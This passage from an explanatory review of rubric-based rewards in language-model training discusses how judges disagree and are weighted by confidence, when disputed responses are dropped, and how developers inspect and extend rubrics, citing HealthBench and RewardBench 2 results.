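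### Judges that are unsure or disagree

The reward depends on the judge as well as the rubric, because judges apply the same rubric differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

They then combined two judges, each of which reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 5. From the probabilities of the five ratings, they compute each judge's average rating E and its variance, and weight the judge by

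c = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 4, so E is 4 and c is 1. The other splits its probability equally between 1 and 5, so E is 3, the variance is 4 and c is 0.2. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2, or 3.83, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

When the two judges' ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the method drops the response. Its reward becomes the average of the other responses to the prompt, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The results on HealthBench were:

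| Judges | Reward | All responses | Disputed responses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

The best single judge scored 0.339, so neither averaging nor confidence weighting beat it without dropping disputed responses. But the benefit of dropping them is less certain than the table suggests. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the first pair of judges scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.330 with the chosen threshold and 0.273 with a slightly looser one, which removed only 2% of the responses. Removing so few should not lower the score by four points, so differences between training runs probably account for some of these swings. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using prompts from the same benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, where they averaged five runs,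 the lead over the best single judge was not significant (0.412 to 0.406).

Dropping a response also discards the reason the judges disagreed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one judge may have noticed a safety problem that the other missed.

### What a developer can read and correct

A weighted sum can be broken down into its individual verdicts. For the padded answer about acidosis, the verdicts show that the dose is wrong, whereas a 7.6 from a judge or a 3.2 from a scalar reward model gives no reason. The developer can also correct the rubric directly, without collecting new comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion to every rubric, with as much weight as an average group, which asked whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1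 with the rewritten groups. Some improvement was likely because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, but the gains show how much the results depend on which criteria the rubric includes.

Someone has to notice that a rubric lacks a criterion before adding it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric written in one pass rewards listing all the companies, describing each one and organizing the list clearly. A superficial overview of famous companies passes. No criterion covers whether the task is feasible, so an honest answer that explains the problem and proposes a narrower scope would lose points.

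Fu and colleagues reduce such gaps by having a language model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. When gpt-oss-120b both wrote the criteria and judged the responses, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 64.4% to 74.5%. This score is more transparent than a scalar model's, but it was still less accurate than the best scalar model in the benchmark's published comparison, which scored 84.1.

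Longer lists can also distort the weights. Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates, reasoning that repetition across roles may signal importance. Their NASDAQ rubric has one criterion for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad. Each has a weight of 3, so these overlapping criteria account for 6 of the 25 points. In other cases the stated weights hardly matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

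A weighted sum of verdicts also lets one strength offset an unrelated fault, as ArmoRM's total does. The verdicts themselves can be wrong too. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for "vacuous credit" by removing the evidence a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still marks the criterion as met.
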